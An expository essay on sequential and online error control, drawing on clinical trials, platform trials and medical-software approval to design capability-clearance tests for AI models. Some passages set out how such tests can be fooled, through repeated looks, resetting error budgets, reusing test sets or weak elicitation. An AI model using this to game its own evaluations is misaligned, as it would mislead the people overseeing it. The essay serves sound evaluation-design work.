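Proschan and colleagues compare an analyst who tests repeatedly without correcting for it to a dart thrower who gets ten throws to hit the target. If a drug has no effect and the analyst tests at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 14.2%. The chance is 19.3% with ten looks and approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. With five independent experiments, it would be 22.6%. Five looks at one trial raise the chance less because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results are positively correlated.

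Early looks are the most likely to mislead, because a few deaths either way can swing a small sample. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a leukaemia trial in which, partway through, an extra course of treatment seemed to save lives. The monitoring committee saw the apparent benefit grow and kept the trial recruiting. By the end, 157 patients given the extra course had died, compared with 140 who were not. The trial had no agreed stopping rule, so the decision to continue depended entirely on the committee's judgement.

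### Two ways to raise the bar

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using one stricter boundary at every look. For five looks and a total error of 5%, it is 2.413. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a falling boundary in 1979, and BHAT's committee adopted it from a copy of their paper circulated before publication. At look *i* of *K* the boundary is

*C* / √(*i*/*K*)

where *C* is a constant that brings the total error to 5%. It is 2.040 for five looks and 2.063 for the seven planned in BHAT.

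| Look | Pocock boundary | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Two-sided p-value needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but is stricter at the final look, where a result of 2.2 would no longer be significant. To keep 90% power over five looks, a trial needs about 21% more patients with Pocock's boundary but only 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock later advised against his own method. O'Brien and Fleming's falling boundary is also strictest early, when data are sparse and may come from unusual patients.

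With either boundary, a trial that stops early overestimates the benefit on average, because trials tend to stop when the estimate happens to be high. Similarly, a model that a company clears early will tend to look less capable than it is.

### Looks that nobody planned

Both methods assume that equal amounts of information arrive between looks, but in BHAT the amounts were unequal. Proschan and colleagues estimated that 398 deaths would occur by the scheduled end. On that estimate, the April 1981 look had 62% of the expected information where the boundary assumed 71%, and the October look had 80% where it assumed 86%. DeMets and Lan (1994) recall in *Interim Analysis* that critics raised this after the trial and also asked what the committee would have done if it had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth looks.

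Gordon Lan and David DeMets had answered in 1983 with the spending function. It treats the permitted error as a budget and fixes how much of it a trial may have used by the time a given fraction of the information has arrived. Call that fraction *t*. A function that closely follows the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is

α(*t*) = 2 · [1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below *x*, and *z* is set so that α(1) equals the whole budget. For a 2.5% budget, *z* is 2.241. Suppose a committee allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit and happens to look at the data when 20% of the information is in, when 50% is in, and at the end.

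1. At 20%, the formula releases about 0.00005% of error. A statistic with no true effect behind it exceeds 4.877 that often, so 4.877 is the boundary.
2. At 50%, the cumulative allowance is 0.15%. The committee needs a boundary that brings the chance of having crossed at either look up to 0.15%, and a computer gives 2.963.
3. At the end, the allowance is the full 2.5%, and the same calculation gives 1.969. Without any earlier looks it would have been 1.960.

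A committee that preferred to spend α evenly could use α(*t*) = 0.025*t*, which would give boundaries of 2.576, 2.377 and 2.141 at the same three looks. The committee must choose its function before seeing the data, but it need not fix the number or dates of the looks. With the real death counts from BHAT, the first function would have put the boundary a little above 2.6 in April 1981 and at about 2.3 in October, so it would have led to the same decisions.

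The most obvious abuse is to call extra meetings when the result gets close. Proschan and colleagues report that even someone who timed the looks to cheat could raise the error rate by only about a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. This holds for the usual smooth functions. A function that releases a lot of error in one sudden step is easier to exploit, and DeMets and Lan note that the error rate can double in the worst case.

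### Harm and futility

BHAT stopped for benefit, but a trial can also stop for harm or for futility, meaning that it has little chance of reaching a useful answer. The evidence needed for each can differ because the mistakes have different consequences. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs meant to steady the heartbeat turned out to be harmful, and the trial stopped testing two of them after less than 10% of the expected events had occurred. For the remaining drug, the investigators allowed a 5% error rate for wrongly concluding harm and 2.5% for wrongly concluding benefit. This made harm easier to declare, which was reasonable given the earlier results.

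*Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, a guide to planning interim analyses, argues that a committee should be free to stop a trial for safety without any statistical threshold. Futility rules usually let a trial stop when conditional power falls below a chosen level, commonly between 10% and 20%. Proschan and colleagues prefer to treat such a rule as advice and to set the benefit boundary as if there were no futility rule. A committee can then overrule the futility rule without raising the chance of a false claim of benefit.

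The same asymmetry is useful in testing an AI model that is presumed dangerous until shown otherwise. Clearing the model corresponds to declaring benefit, so it needs the strict boundary. Evidence that the model has the capability corresponds to evidence of harm, and a company can reasonably act on it sooner. The sequential test described earlier, which clears a model when its ratio reaches 20 and stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to 0.10, has this asymmetry. The lower limit is a futility rule, and testers who ignore it still falsely clear no more than 5% of models at the safety level.

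### Tests that allow a look at any time

A spending function needs an estimate of the total information, which in BHAT was 398 deaths. A company that keeps adding tests until its release date may have no such total, but it could use anytime-valid tests, which don't require one.

They use e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A running series of such numbers is an e-process if that average stays at or below 1 whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop. The ratio in the sequential test is an example. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 and each success by 0.2, so if the model's true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

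0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1

If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that is fair at best. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, and *P* is the chance of ever getting there, the gambler's average holding is at least 20 × *P* dollars. That average cannot be more than $1, so *P* is at most 5%. This limit holds however often the gambler counts the money, so testers may inspect an e-process after every trial, or stop whenever they choose.

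E-values from successive batches can also be multiplied together, even if the first result was the reason for running the second batch. Forty failures in a row bring the ratio to 5.2, which is too low to clear the model. Forty more failures multiply the ratio by 5.2 again, bringing it to 27, which is enough to clear the model. Because the test allows this, it needs 73 failures in a row to clear a model, while a binomial test needs only 59.

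### Auditors who choose the next question

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which each answer influences the next question. Such audits often involve only 10 to 50 cases, and an ordinary test supports few conclusions about them because the auditor deliberately looks for failures.

Zhou and colleagues set up two null hypotheses. Under "the model's null", the system meets a minimum standard in every sizeable group of inputs, such as those making up at least 5% of the total. Under "the auditor's null", the auditor's search will settle on a group where the system falls short before using up a set budget of questions. The audit has found a weakness if it rejects the model's null, and the system passes if the auditor's null is rejected. Each null has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either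 reaches 20.

They tried this on simulated systems answering 448 advanced science questions, with a standard of 85% accuracy. Some systems had a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where to look could prove the weakness in about 15 to 25 observations, in line with the paper's headline figure of as few as 20. Auditors who had to discover the weakness needed more, though the adaptive ones did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan. When a system had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

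Twenty observations are enough only because the gap was so large. In the most degraded system, accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%, so wrong answers accumulated quickly. Twenty observations would be too few to clear a model of a rare ability. Against a 5% safety level, no valid e-value can exceed 1/0.95²⁰, or 2.8, after twenty failures, and passing requires an e-value of 20.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, before the auditor's budget runs out, no valid procedure can have a higher chance of passing a sound system than its permitted chance of wrongly passing a faulty one. The value of a later pass still depends on how well the auditor searched. In their experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a real weakness, because they rarely asked about the subjects that would have revealed it. The statistics were correct, since the systems had passed those particular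 audits, but a reader could easily mistake the result for proof of general soundness.

### Looks at a model under development

The error guarantees in a trial like BHAT assume a fixed treatment, a single endpoint and exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. BHAT nearly met all three assumptions, since the protocol set the dose, the endpoint was death from any cause, and random assignment kept the two groups comparable even if early patients differed from later ones. A model under development can violate all three.

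**The treatment changes.** Each training checkpoint is a somewhat different model, and usually a more capable one. Suppose testers run 60 trials on an early checkpoint without a success and then carry the ratio over to the finished model. They need only 13 more failures to reach 20. A finished model exactly at the 5% safety level would get through those 13 trials without a success 51% of the time, so the 5% limit on false clearance no longer holds. An anytime-valid test does not fix this, because it permits any number of looks at one hypothesis, and the hypothesis has changed. Testers have to restart the ratio at 1 for the model the company means to release.

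Starting again does not fully control the error if the company can choose among checkpoints. If five checkpoints are all at the safety level and the company releases the first one to pass, its chance of a false clearance can reach 22.6%. Splitting one error budget among the five would bring it back to 5%. A long series of separate releases raises the same problem on a larger scale. Evidence that a checkpoint has the capability carries forward more easily, because the finished model probably has it too unless later training removed it.

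**The endpoint changes.** Better elicitation alters what a trial measures. Thirty failures with a plain prompt are weak evidence of the success rate with good tools and a longer time limit, so testers cannot count them towards clearing the model under those conditions. They can still keep a running test for the presence of the capability. Under its null hypothesis, every method available to the testers gives a success rate of 5% or less, so they can switch methods at any time without invalidating the test.

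Suppose they start with $1 and bet on a success rate of 20%, so that each success multiplies their money by 4 and each failure by 0.84. Thirty failures with the plain prompt would leave them with less than a cent, and a better method would then have to succeed six times in a row to bring them to $20. If they had set aside ten cents at the start for the next method, four successes in a row would turn that into $25.60. The best-performing test in Zhou and colleagues' experiments does something similar, spreading the stake over many possible starting points because an auditor may need time to find the weakness.

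Sometimes the company replaces the test, for instance because a benchmark has become too easy. The boundaries used in BHAT depend on how the statistics at successive looks are related, which is unknown once the test changes. Proschan and colleagues suggest using the Bonferroni correction instead, because it does not depend on that relationship. The shares of error need not be equal, so a company planning three looks at one finished model could allow 0.1% for each of the first two and 4.8% for the last. At a 5% safety level, the last look would need 60 clean trials instead of 59. An early look would need 135, so the company would rarely clear a model early, but early looks are mainly useful for finding problems.

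**The data stop being exchangeable.** Rerunning failed tasks weakens a fixed-length test, and it also breaks the betting argument. That argument requires a model at the safety level to have at least a 5% chance of success on each new trial, whatever the earlier results, and the chance is probably lower on a task the model keeps failing. Choosing tasks by hand causes a similar problem if testers gradually favour tasks that are hard for the model. For a clearance test, testers need to draw new tasks at random from the population the claim is about.

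A company can recreate most of the trial's conditions by splitting testing into two stages. During development, testers can look at the results as often as they like, choose their own tasks and change methods, because they are trying to find the capability and the strongest way to elicit it. Then the company freezes the model, fixes the elicitation method and runs the clearance test on unused tasks. If it retrains the model after a failed test, the next version needs a new test with new tasks and a share of the error budget that the first test did not use.

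## Sharing out error over an open-ended series: platform trials

A company can divide an error budget among a known number of checkpoints, such as five, but it does not know how many models it will release. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol, drop those that perform poorly and add new ones as they become available. Such a trial has no fixed end, so investigators must decide about each treatment without knowing how many will follow.

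*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes STAMPEDE, a platform trial in advanced prostate cancer that began with five experimental arms, B to F, and added arm G in 2011 and arm H in 2013. The investigators compared each arm with a shared control group. They set an error rate for each comparison and planned its interim analyses, but did not divide a single error rate among the arms. If no treatment worked, seven independent comparisons at 2.5% each would give about a 16% chance of at least one false claim of benefit. The shared control group makes this chance somewhat lower.

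Correcting for multiple tests could have changed the conclusions. The published p-values for survival were 0.006 for docetaxel, 0.022 for docetaxel with zoledronic acid and below 0.001 for abiraterone. A Bonferroni correction for seven tests at an overall 5% would have set the limit at 0.0071, and docetaxel with zoledronic acid would have failed. If the planners had allowed for twenty treatments, the limit would have been 0.0025, and docetaxel alone would have failed too. The result for docetaxel would have depended on a guess about how many other treatments might join the trial.

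### Should separate questions share an error rate?

Opponents of correction point out that seven teams running separate trials would not have to share an error rate. They argue that a useful drug should not face a stricter test just because it shares a protocol with others. *ADDIS-Graphs for online error control with application to platform trials* (2023) notes another objection, that strict control makes a trial more likely to miss treatments that work.

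In *Online error control for platform trials*, Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022) found that testing twenty useless treatments without correction, each at a 2.5% error rate, could produce at least one false success up to 40% of the time. They call correction across distinct treatments controversial, but note that regulators may require it and that it may be desirable when the treatments are related. A shared control group also links the errors, because several useless treatments can look effective at once if the control patients happen to do badly.

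Successive AI models also raise separate questions, but the same company tests them against the same threat, and the public bears the harm from any false clearance. If the company wants to promise that it will probably never wrongly clear a model, it has to control the error over the whole series, because a 5% error rate for each model does not support that promise by itself.

### A budget with no last test

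Statisticians call this problem online multiple testing. Hypotheses arrive one at a time, and the tester decides each one without seeing later results. A single test may include several looks at the data, with its share of the allowed error divided among them.

The simplest method, alpha-spending, gives each test a share of a fixed budget and makes the shares shrink fast enough that they never add up to more than the whole. If the budget is α, the *k*-th test can have

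α / (*k*(*k* + 1))

This works because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1). When the shares are added, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the first *k* tests together use α · (1 − 1/(*k* + 1)). The total stays below α however long the series lasts.

Suppose a company sets a total false-clearance budget of 5% and clears a model only if it fails every trial, with enough trials to rule out a 5% success rate.

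| Release | Error allowed | Clean trials needed | Chance of clearing a model at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 94 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 125 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.012% | 177 | 17% |

Without a shared budget, every release would need 59 clean trials, and a model at 1% would have a 55% chance of being cleared. The number of trials grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error allowed. The loss of power is more serious. To have at least a 90% chance of clearing a model at 1%, the company would need 153 trials per release without a shared budget, allowing three successes. With a shared budget, it would need 173 trials at the first release, allowing three successes, and 378 at the tenth, allowing six.

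Running 378 trials would cost less than $6,000, at $15 for a complex agent run. Writing the tasks could cost far more. At about $3,900 each, the price per contract in the benchmark mentioned earlier, 378 new tasks would cost about $1.5 million and 153 would cost about $0.6 million. If the company does not pay for longer tests, more of the harmless later models will fail to clear, and their users will face safeguards that the models do not need.

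A company with many past releases also faces a stricter test than a newcomer with an identical model, so it has a reason to restart the count, perhaps by renaming a product line, or to present a new model as a variant of an old one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) forbids resetting the count after a rejection or a change of strategy. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that a regulator set one error budget for the whole firm and let the firm divide it among its products. The shares need not be equal, but the firm must fix them in advance.

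### Models that use up the budget for nothing

If a company's first nine models are far below the threshold, they pose no risk of false clearance, yet they still use up 4.5 percentage points of the 5% budget. If the next three models are above the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing any of them is at most 0.12%. A company that wants this extra protection should openly choose a smaller budget, because here the strictness comes only from the number of earlier releases.

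A company that keeps its safeguards on after a failed clearance can use a simpler method, called a fixed sequence. It tests every release at the full 5% level until one fails to clear, then applies the safeguards to every later model without testing for clearance again. It can make a false clearance only if it clears the first model that is truly at or above the threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) includes this method in a simulation of up to 100 harmful software candidates. With 100 candidates each tested at an uncorrected 5% level, a harmful release occurred 97.5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3.0%. With a fixed sequence, a harmful release could occur only if the first candidate passed.

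The drawback is that after one false alarm, no later release can clear. Jinjin Tian and Aaditya Ramdas describe a compromise, online fallback, in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). Each release receives its usual shrinking share, and a release that clears also passes its whole allowance to the next one. After nine clearances in a row, the tenth release has an allowance of 4.55% and needs 61 clean trials instead of 151. If the tenth fails to clear, its allowance is lost, and the eleventh needs 154 clean trials.

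Passing on the allowance from a correct clearance is safe because that clearance was not an error. A wrong clearance passes on an allowance that it should not, but any further false clearances do not add to the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one.

Tian and Ramdas's other method, ADDIS-Spending, saves budget on tests with clear results in either direction. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, explain how it works. With their main settings, the procedure is:

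1. Reduce every allowance to 60% of its usual size.
2. After each test, check whether the p-value was above 0.2 and no higher than 0.8. If so, move to the next, smaller share.
3. Otherwise keep the same share for the next test.

With the budget above, the first release would be tested at the 1.5% level and need 82 clean trials. The tenth would still need 82 after nine easy clearances, and so would the eleventh if the tenth failed badly enough to give a p-value above 0.8. ADDIS-Spending therefore handles an occasional failed clearance better than online fallback does, but its guarantee requires independent tests.

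### Any error, or a proportion of errors

Family-wise control becomes demanding in a long series because a single error counts as failure. A more lenient measure is the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of rejected null hypotheses that are true. When a company is clearing models, this is the expected proportion of clearances that are false. A company that makes 100 clearances could therefore make several mistakes and stay within a 5% limit.

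Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing, published in 2008, adjusts the error budget after each test. In the version deVadoss uses, a company with a 4% budget might test the next model at a 2% error rate. If the model fails to clear, the budget falls by 2.04 percentage points to 1.96%. If the model clears, the budget rises by 5 points to 9%. As long as clearances continue, the budget need not shrink towards zero. The method controls the marginal false discovery rate, a close relative of the false discovery rate that compares the expected number of false clearances with the expected number of all clearances.

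deVadoss simulated a product that its maker withdraws and submits for certification 24 times, with 400 trials each time. About 70% of the submissions were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the 5% limit.

| Method | Acceptable submissions certified | Chance of at least one false certification | Marginal false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget halved each time | 21% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
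| Fixed error rate each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

deVadoss presents alpha-investing as a way to keep certifying under a real guarantee, and suggests that the proportion of bad certifications is arguably what a regulator cares about. In this simulation, though, uncorrected testing did slightly better than alpha-investing on all three measures, although it came with no guarantee across submissions. Halving is also a harsh schedule. Its tenth test receives about 0.005% of error, a ninth of what the α/(*k*(*k* + 1)) rule would allow.

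The false discovery rate is a poor target for errors that could be catastrophic. A company that clears nineteen harmless models and one very dangerous one has a false discovery proportion of only 5%, but the nineteen correct clearances don't reduce the harm the dangerous model could do. Under alpha-investing, clearing small, harmless models would increase the error allowance for testing the company's most capable one. The false discovery rate is also an average, and the actual proportion over a dozen releases can be far from it.

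False discovery rate control would suit alarms better. If a company presumes models safe until shown otherwise, the rate is the expected share of its alarms that are false. Limiting that share is reasonable because most false alarms can be reversed and the harm from them builds up gradually. Regulators of confirmatory drug trials usually expect family-wise control, and Yao and colleagues cite an argument that false discovery rate control does not comply with current regulatory policy.

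### Agents that update themselves

Several papers from October and November 2026 apply these budgets to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or workflows, and to other systems that need repeated certification. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that make an agent worse by more than a set tolerance. They ran 30 rounds of updates on three benchmarks with two models. When an agent accepted every update that raised its validation score, on average 45.6% of accepted updates brought no real improvement. Their method reduced this to 2.8%. Two methods with family-wise control together accepted only three updates across all runs.

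Their generous budget, though, allowed 30% of accepted updates to be unacceptable, defined as losing at least ten percentage points. That may be fine for an agent answering questions, since a later update can repair a bad one. Agents that accepted anything promising still gained about 23.6 points on average, compared with 24.8 under the new method. But a company cannot repair the harm from a false clearance by testing its next model more carefully. The guarantee also depends on an assumed upper limit for the bias from reusing validation data, and Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate that limit from the data.

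Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead keep the family-wise standard in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their method certifies control policies trained in simulation before they are used in the real environment. It combines the α/(*k*(*k* + 1)) schedule with online fallback and an anytime-valid test. They assume that the first policy is safe, that costs have a known upper limit, that test runs are independent and that the environment does not change. Their three experiments all used simulated environments, so nobody has yet shown that these assumptions hold in a real one.

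In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) test each new version of an AI data analyst on fresh simulated data in which the null hypothesis is true, so any rejection is a false positive. Their error shares shrink as 1/*k*², and the data needed also grow only with the logarithm of the number of updates. In two examples with a 5% target, the analysts' false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this validation and stayed at or below 4.5% with it. The growing sample is practical there because a computer can generate as many datasets as the test requires, but nobody can generate realistic tests of bioweapons skill as easily.

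### When releases share the same tests

Some procedures allow for dependence between the tests of successive models and others do not:

| Procedure | What it limits | Relationship between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| Online fallback | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| ADDIS-Spending | Family-wise error rate | Independent |
| LOND, which raises the allowance with each rejection | False discovery rate | Independent or positively related |
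| Gao and colleagues' method, based on e-values | False discovery rate | Any, if each e-value is valid given earlier results |

*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) explains the first row with the Bonferroni inequality, by which the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, however the tests are related. Violating ADDIS-Spending's independence requirement may do little harm. In Yao and colleagues' simulations of twenty arms with a shared control group, the procedure's family-wise error rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.9% under the main settings, but rose as high as 8.7% under more extreme settings with all the arms overlapping completely. For a series of clearances, online fallback seems the better choice, since it needs few trials while models keep passing and does not require independence.

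A procedure that allows any relationship between tests still works only if each test has its stated error rate. Weak elicitation can raise that rate for every release at once. In Lonkar's simulation of a fault of this kind, an automated grader overrated the candidates' improvement by 0.25 on a scale where harmful candidates were truly worse by 0.10. Although the error budget shrank correctly over ten candidates, at least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. No harmful candidate passed when the grader was corrected against a reliable reference using separate samples, but with 5,000 samples per measurement, the corrected test also rejected about a third of the good candidates.

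A company that can afford 200 more trials per release may therefore prevent more false clearances by checking its elicitation on a model known to have the capability than by meeting a stricter error limit with the same flawed test.

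## Comparing each version with the last: updates to medical software

A company that releases models often can test less by comparing each new model with one it has already cleared. If the new model does no better on a few quick tests of dangerous skills, the old clearance seems to cover it too. Makers of medical software want a similar shortcut. They can retrain a product on new patient data every month, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers update their products under a procedure it had approved in advance, but it did not specify the procedure. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several possible procedures to see which would keep a product from getting worse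 over a series of approved updates.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

A non-inferiority test checks that a new version is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by the margin or more, so the maker has to supply the evidence against it. Suppose the old version of a program detects 90% of strokes and the margin is 3 points. The maker calculates a confidence interval for the new version's detection rate minus the old one's, and the new version passes if the whole interval lies above −3 points. If both versions truly detect 90% and are tested on separate groups of stroke patients at a 5% error rate, the maker needs about 1,700 patients per group for a 90% chance of passing.

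Finding no significant difference between versions is weak evidence that the new one performs as well as the last. With 50 patients per group, an ordinary test would miss a fall from 90% to 80% about 70% of the time, so a maker who wanted to show that nothing had changed could run a small test.

The margin exists because a slightly less accurate version may be worth having, for instance if it is cheaper or needs fewer measurements. But when each update is compared only with the version before it, a product can lose a little accuracy every time and still pass. Drug researchers call this gradual decline over successive approvals bio-creep.

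### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated a company that proposes a new version of a diagnostic program at every time step. They measured each version's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. An approval counted as bad if the update failed this standard against any previously approved version.

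In one simulation, the maker's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the maker alternated which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternated every ten steps between getting worse and getting better.

| Policy | Compares a new version with | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
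|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; allows no updates | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing; approves every update | Not reported | Not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

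The figures for bad approvals are average counts in the worst window of 15 time steps. In the first simulation, Reset led to bio-creep. It approved about nine updates, and the program's scores fell by about 7 points on both measures. Baseline prevented most of that decline but failed in the second simulation. There, the program had become much better than the original, so a new version could lose most of the improvement and still pass.

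BAC, named after the bad approval count it limits, avoided both failures. It tests a candidate against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first test the candidate fails. This order lets each comparison use the candidate's full share of the error budget. BAC sets the shares so that the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-step window is at most 0.2, and it can reuse a share once that share's test has left the window.

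BABR limits bad approvals relative to the number of times the maker has proved a real improvement, so a maker that has proved more improvements is allowed more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues used proven improvements rather than total approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable relative to the other.

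The stricter policies delayed good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over twenty steps under BAC, compared with 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under the policy of approving everything. All three ended at about 80%.

Each simulation had only 50 runs, so seeing no bad approvals is consistent with up to about a 6% chance of one in any given run. A limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 steps also allows an expected two over 150 steps. Feng and colleagues concluded that these policies could not control error indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates, and suggested that human experts might do a full review every couple of years.

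Changing conditions were a bigger problem. In a simulation where the ranking of versions shifted over time, BAC approved updates that looked better only temporarily, and the program's final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. An AI company has the same difficulty when users get better tools, because two models that performed equally well with the old tools may perform differently with the new ones.

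### Ten small steps to a dangerous model

For a capability threshold, the concern is upward drift. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 25% on a test of dangerous tasks and clears a model that scores 10%. It then clears each new model that scores within 3 points of the last. If every new model uses the full allowance, the fifth reaches 25% and the tenth reaches 40%, even though each passed its comparison with the one before.

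A proper non-inferiority test would slow this down, since a model whose true score is exactly 3 points higher would pass only 5% of the time. Steps of 1.5 points could pass regularly, but only in very large tests, and ten of them would still add 15 points. A company that looks only for a significant increase would let bigger steps through. If it tests each model on 100 separate tasks at a 5% error rate, it would miss a rise from 20% to 23% about 87% of the time. Ten such steps would take the score from 20% to 50%, which the company would almost certainly notice with tests of the same size, but only if it compared the tenth model directly with the starting point.

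The company could stop the drift by comparing every new model with the one that scored 10%, still with an allowance of 3 points. The first release, at 13%, would just pass, and the second, at 16%, would not. That second model may be harmless, but the company would have to test it fully against the threshold before clearing it. Alternatively, the company could use a fixed score, clearing a model only when the upper confidence limit on its success rate is below 25%. The scores of earlier models would then have no effect on the decision.

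Comparing a new model directly with the original also gives a more precise estimate of the total change. If each comparison in a chain uses fresh tasks for both models and has a standard error of 2 points, the total change over ten comparisons has a standard error of 2 × √10, or 6.3 points. A single test of the same size comparing the tenth new model with the original would have a standard error of 2 points.

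The weakness of Baseline matters less here than it did in medicine. Patients are worse off when a program's sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, even if the original program's was lower. But an AI model can be more capable than its predecessor without being too dangerous, as long as it stays below the capability threshold. The company still needs a sound test of the reference model. If weak elicitation produced a score of 10% when the true rate was 18%, and the same shortfall affects later models, a model that scores 17% is already at the threshold.

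### One test set, many updates

A fixed reference does not protect against a developer who has fitted the new version to the test. Good medical test data are scarce, so developers want to reuse the same set for many updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, showed that this can lead to serious errors even if the developer learns only whether each update passed.

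In one simulation, a developer started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it. The developer altered one irrelevant part of the model at a time and, whenever an alteration passed, changed that part further in the same direction. Over fifty updates, each tested at a 10% error rate on the same 100 cases, the developer won approval for at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. The tests measured the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. By the end, the test results indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

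Each approval had leaked a little information about the quirks of those 100 cases. To control the resulting error, Feng, Pennello and colleagues map everything the developer might do:

1. The first update either passes or fails, and the developer may respond differently to each result. There are therefore two possible second updates and four possible third ones.
2. Three tests give a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 hypotheses, and *T* tests give 2ᵀ − 1. The developer will follow only one path, but the procedure has to cover all of them.
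3. Divide the error budget among all the hypotheses in the tree. With a 10% budget and three tests, equal shares are 1.43%.
4. When an update passes, hand its share to later tests on the same path. After one approval the second test could have 2.86%, and after two the third could have 4.29%.

This keeps the probability of approving any unacceptable update within the budget, whichever path the developer takes. Without step 4, the method soon becomes too strict to be useful, because fifteen tests give 32,767 hypotheses, each with an equal share of about 0.0003%. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover more power by accounting for the tendency of successive versions to make the same mistakes. In their most powerful method, the developer also describes in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The closer the actual updates are to that plan, the less correction they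 need.

In a second simulation, a developer retrained a model on new data and could test up to fifteen updates on a set of 800 cases. Equal shares without recycling led to an average of two approvals, compared with 5.5 for the method with the advance plan. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure.

For AI companies, this relaxes the earlier advice to write new tasks after every failed clearance test. Suppose a company tries to train a dangerous skill out of a model, makes up to five attempts and stops at the first version that passes. If the company learns only whether each version passed or failed, the tree has a single path, because another version is tested only after a failure. Giving each of the five versions a 1% share of the allowed error keeps the total false clearance rate at 5%. With a 5% safety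 level, each version would need 90 clean trials, and the company could use the same 90 tasks every time.

The reduction in trials disappears if the developers see the scores. A failed version could have any number of successes, and each number could lead to a different next attempt. Dividing the allowed error equally among all these possibilities would require about 550 clean trials per version. Transcripts reveal more than scores, and no simple count of possibilities covers what a developer might learn from them. A company that wants to reuse a clearance test should therefore have someone outside the development team keep the tasks and report only whether each version passed.

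### Approving the plan for updates in advance

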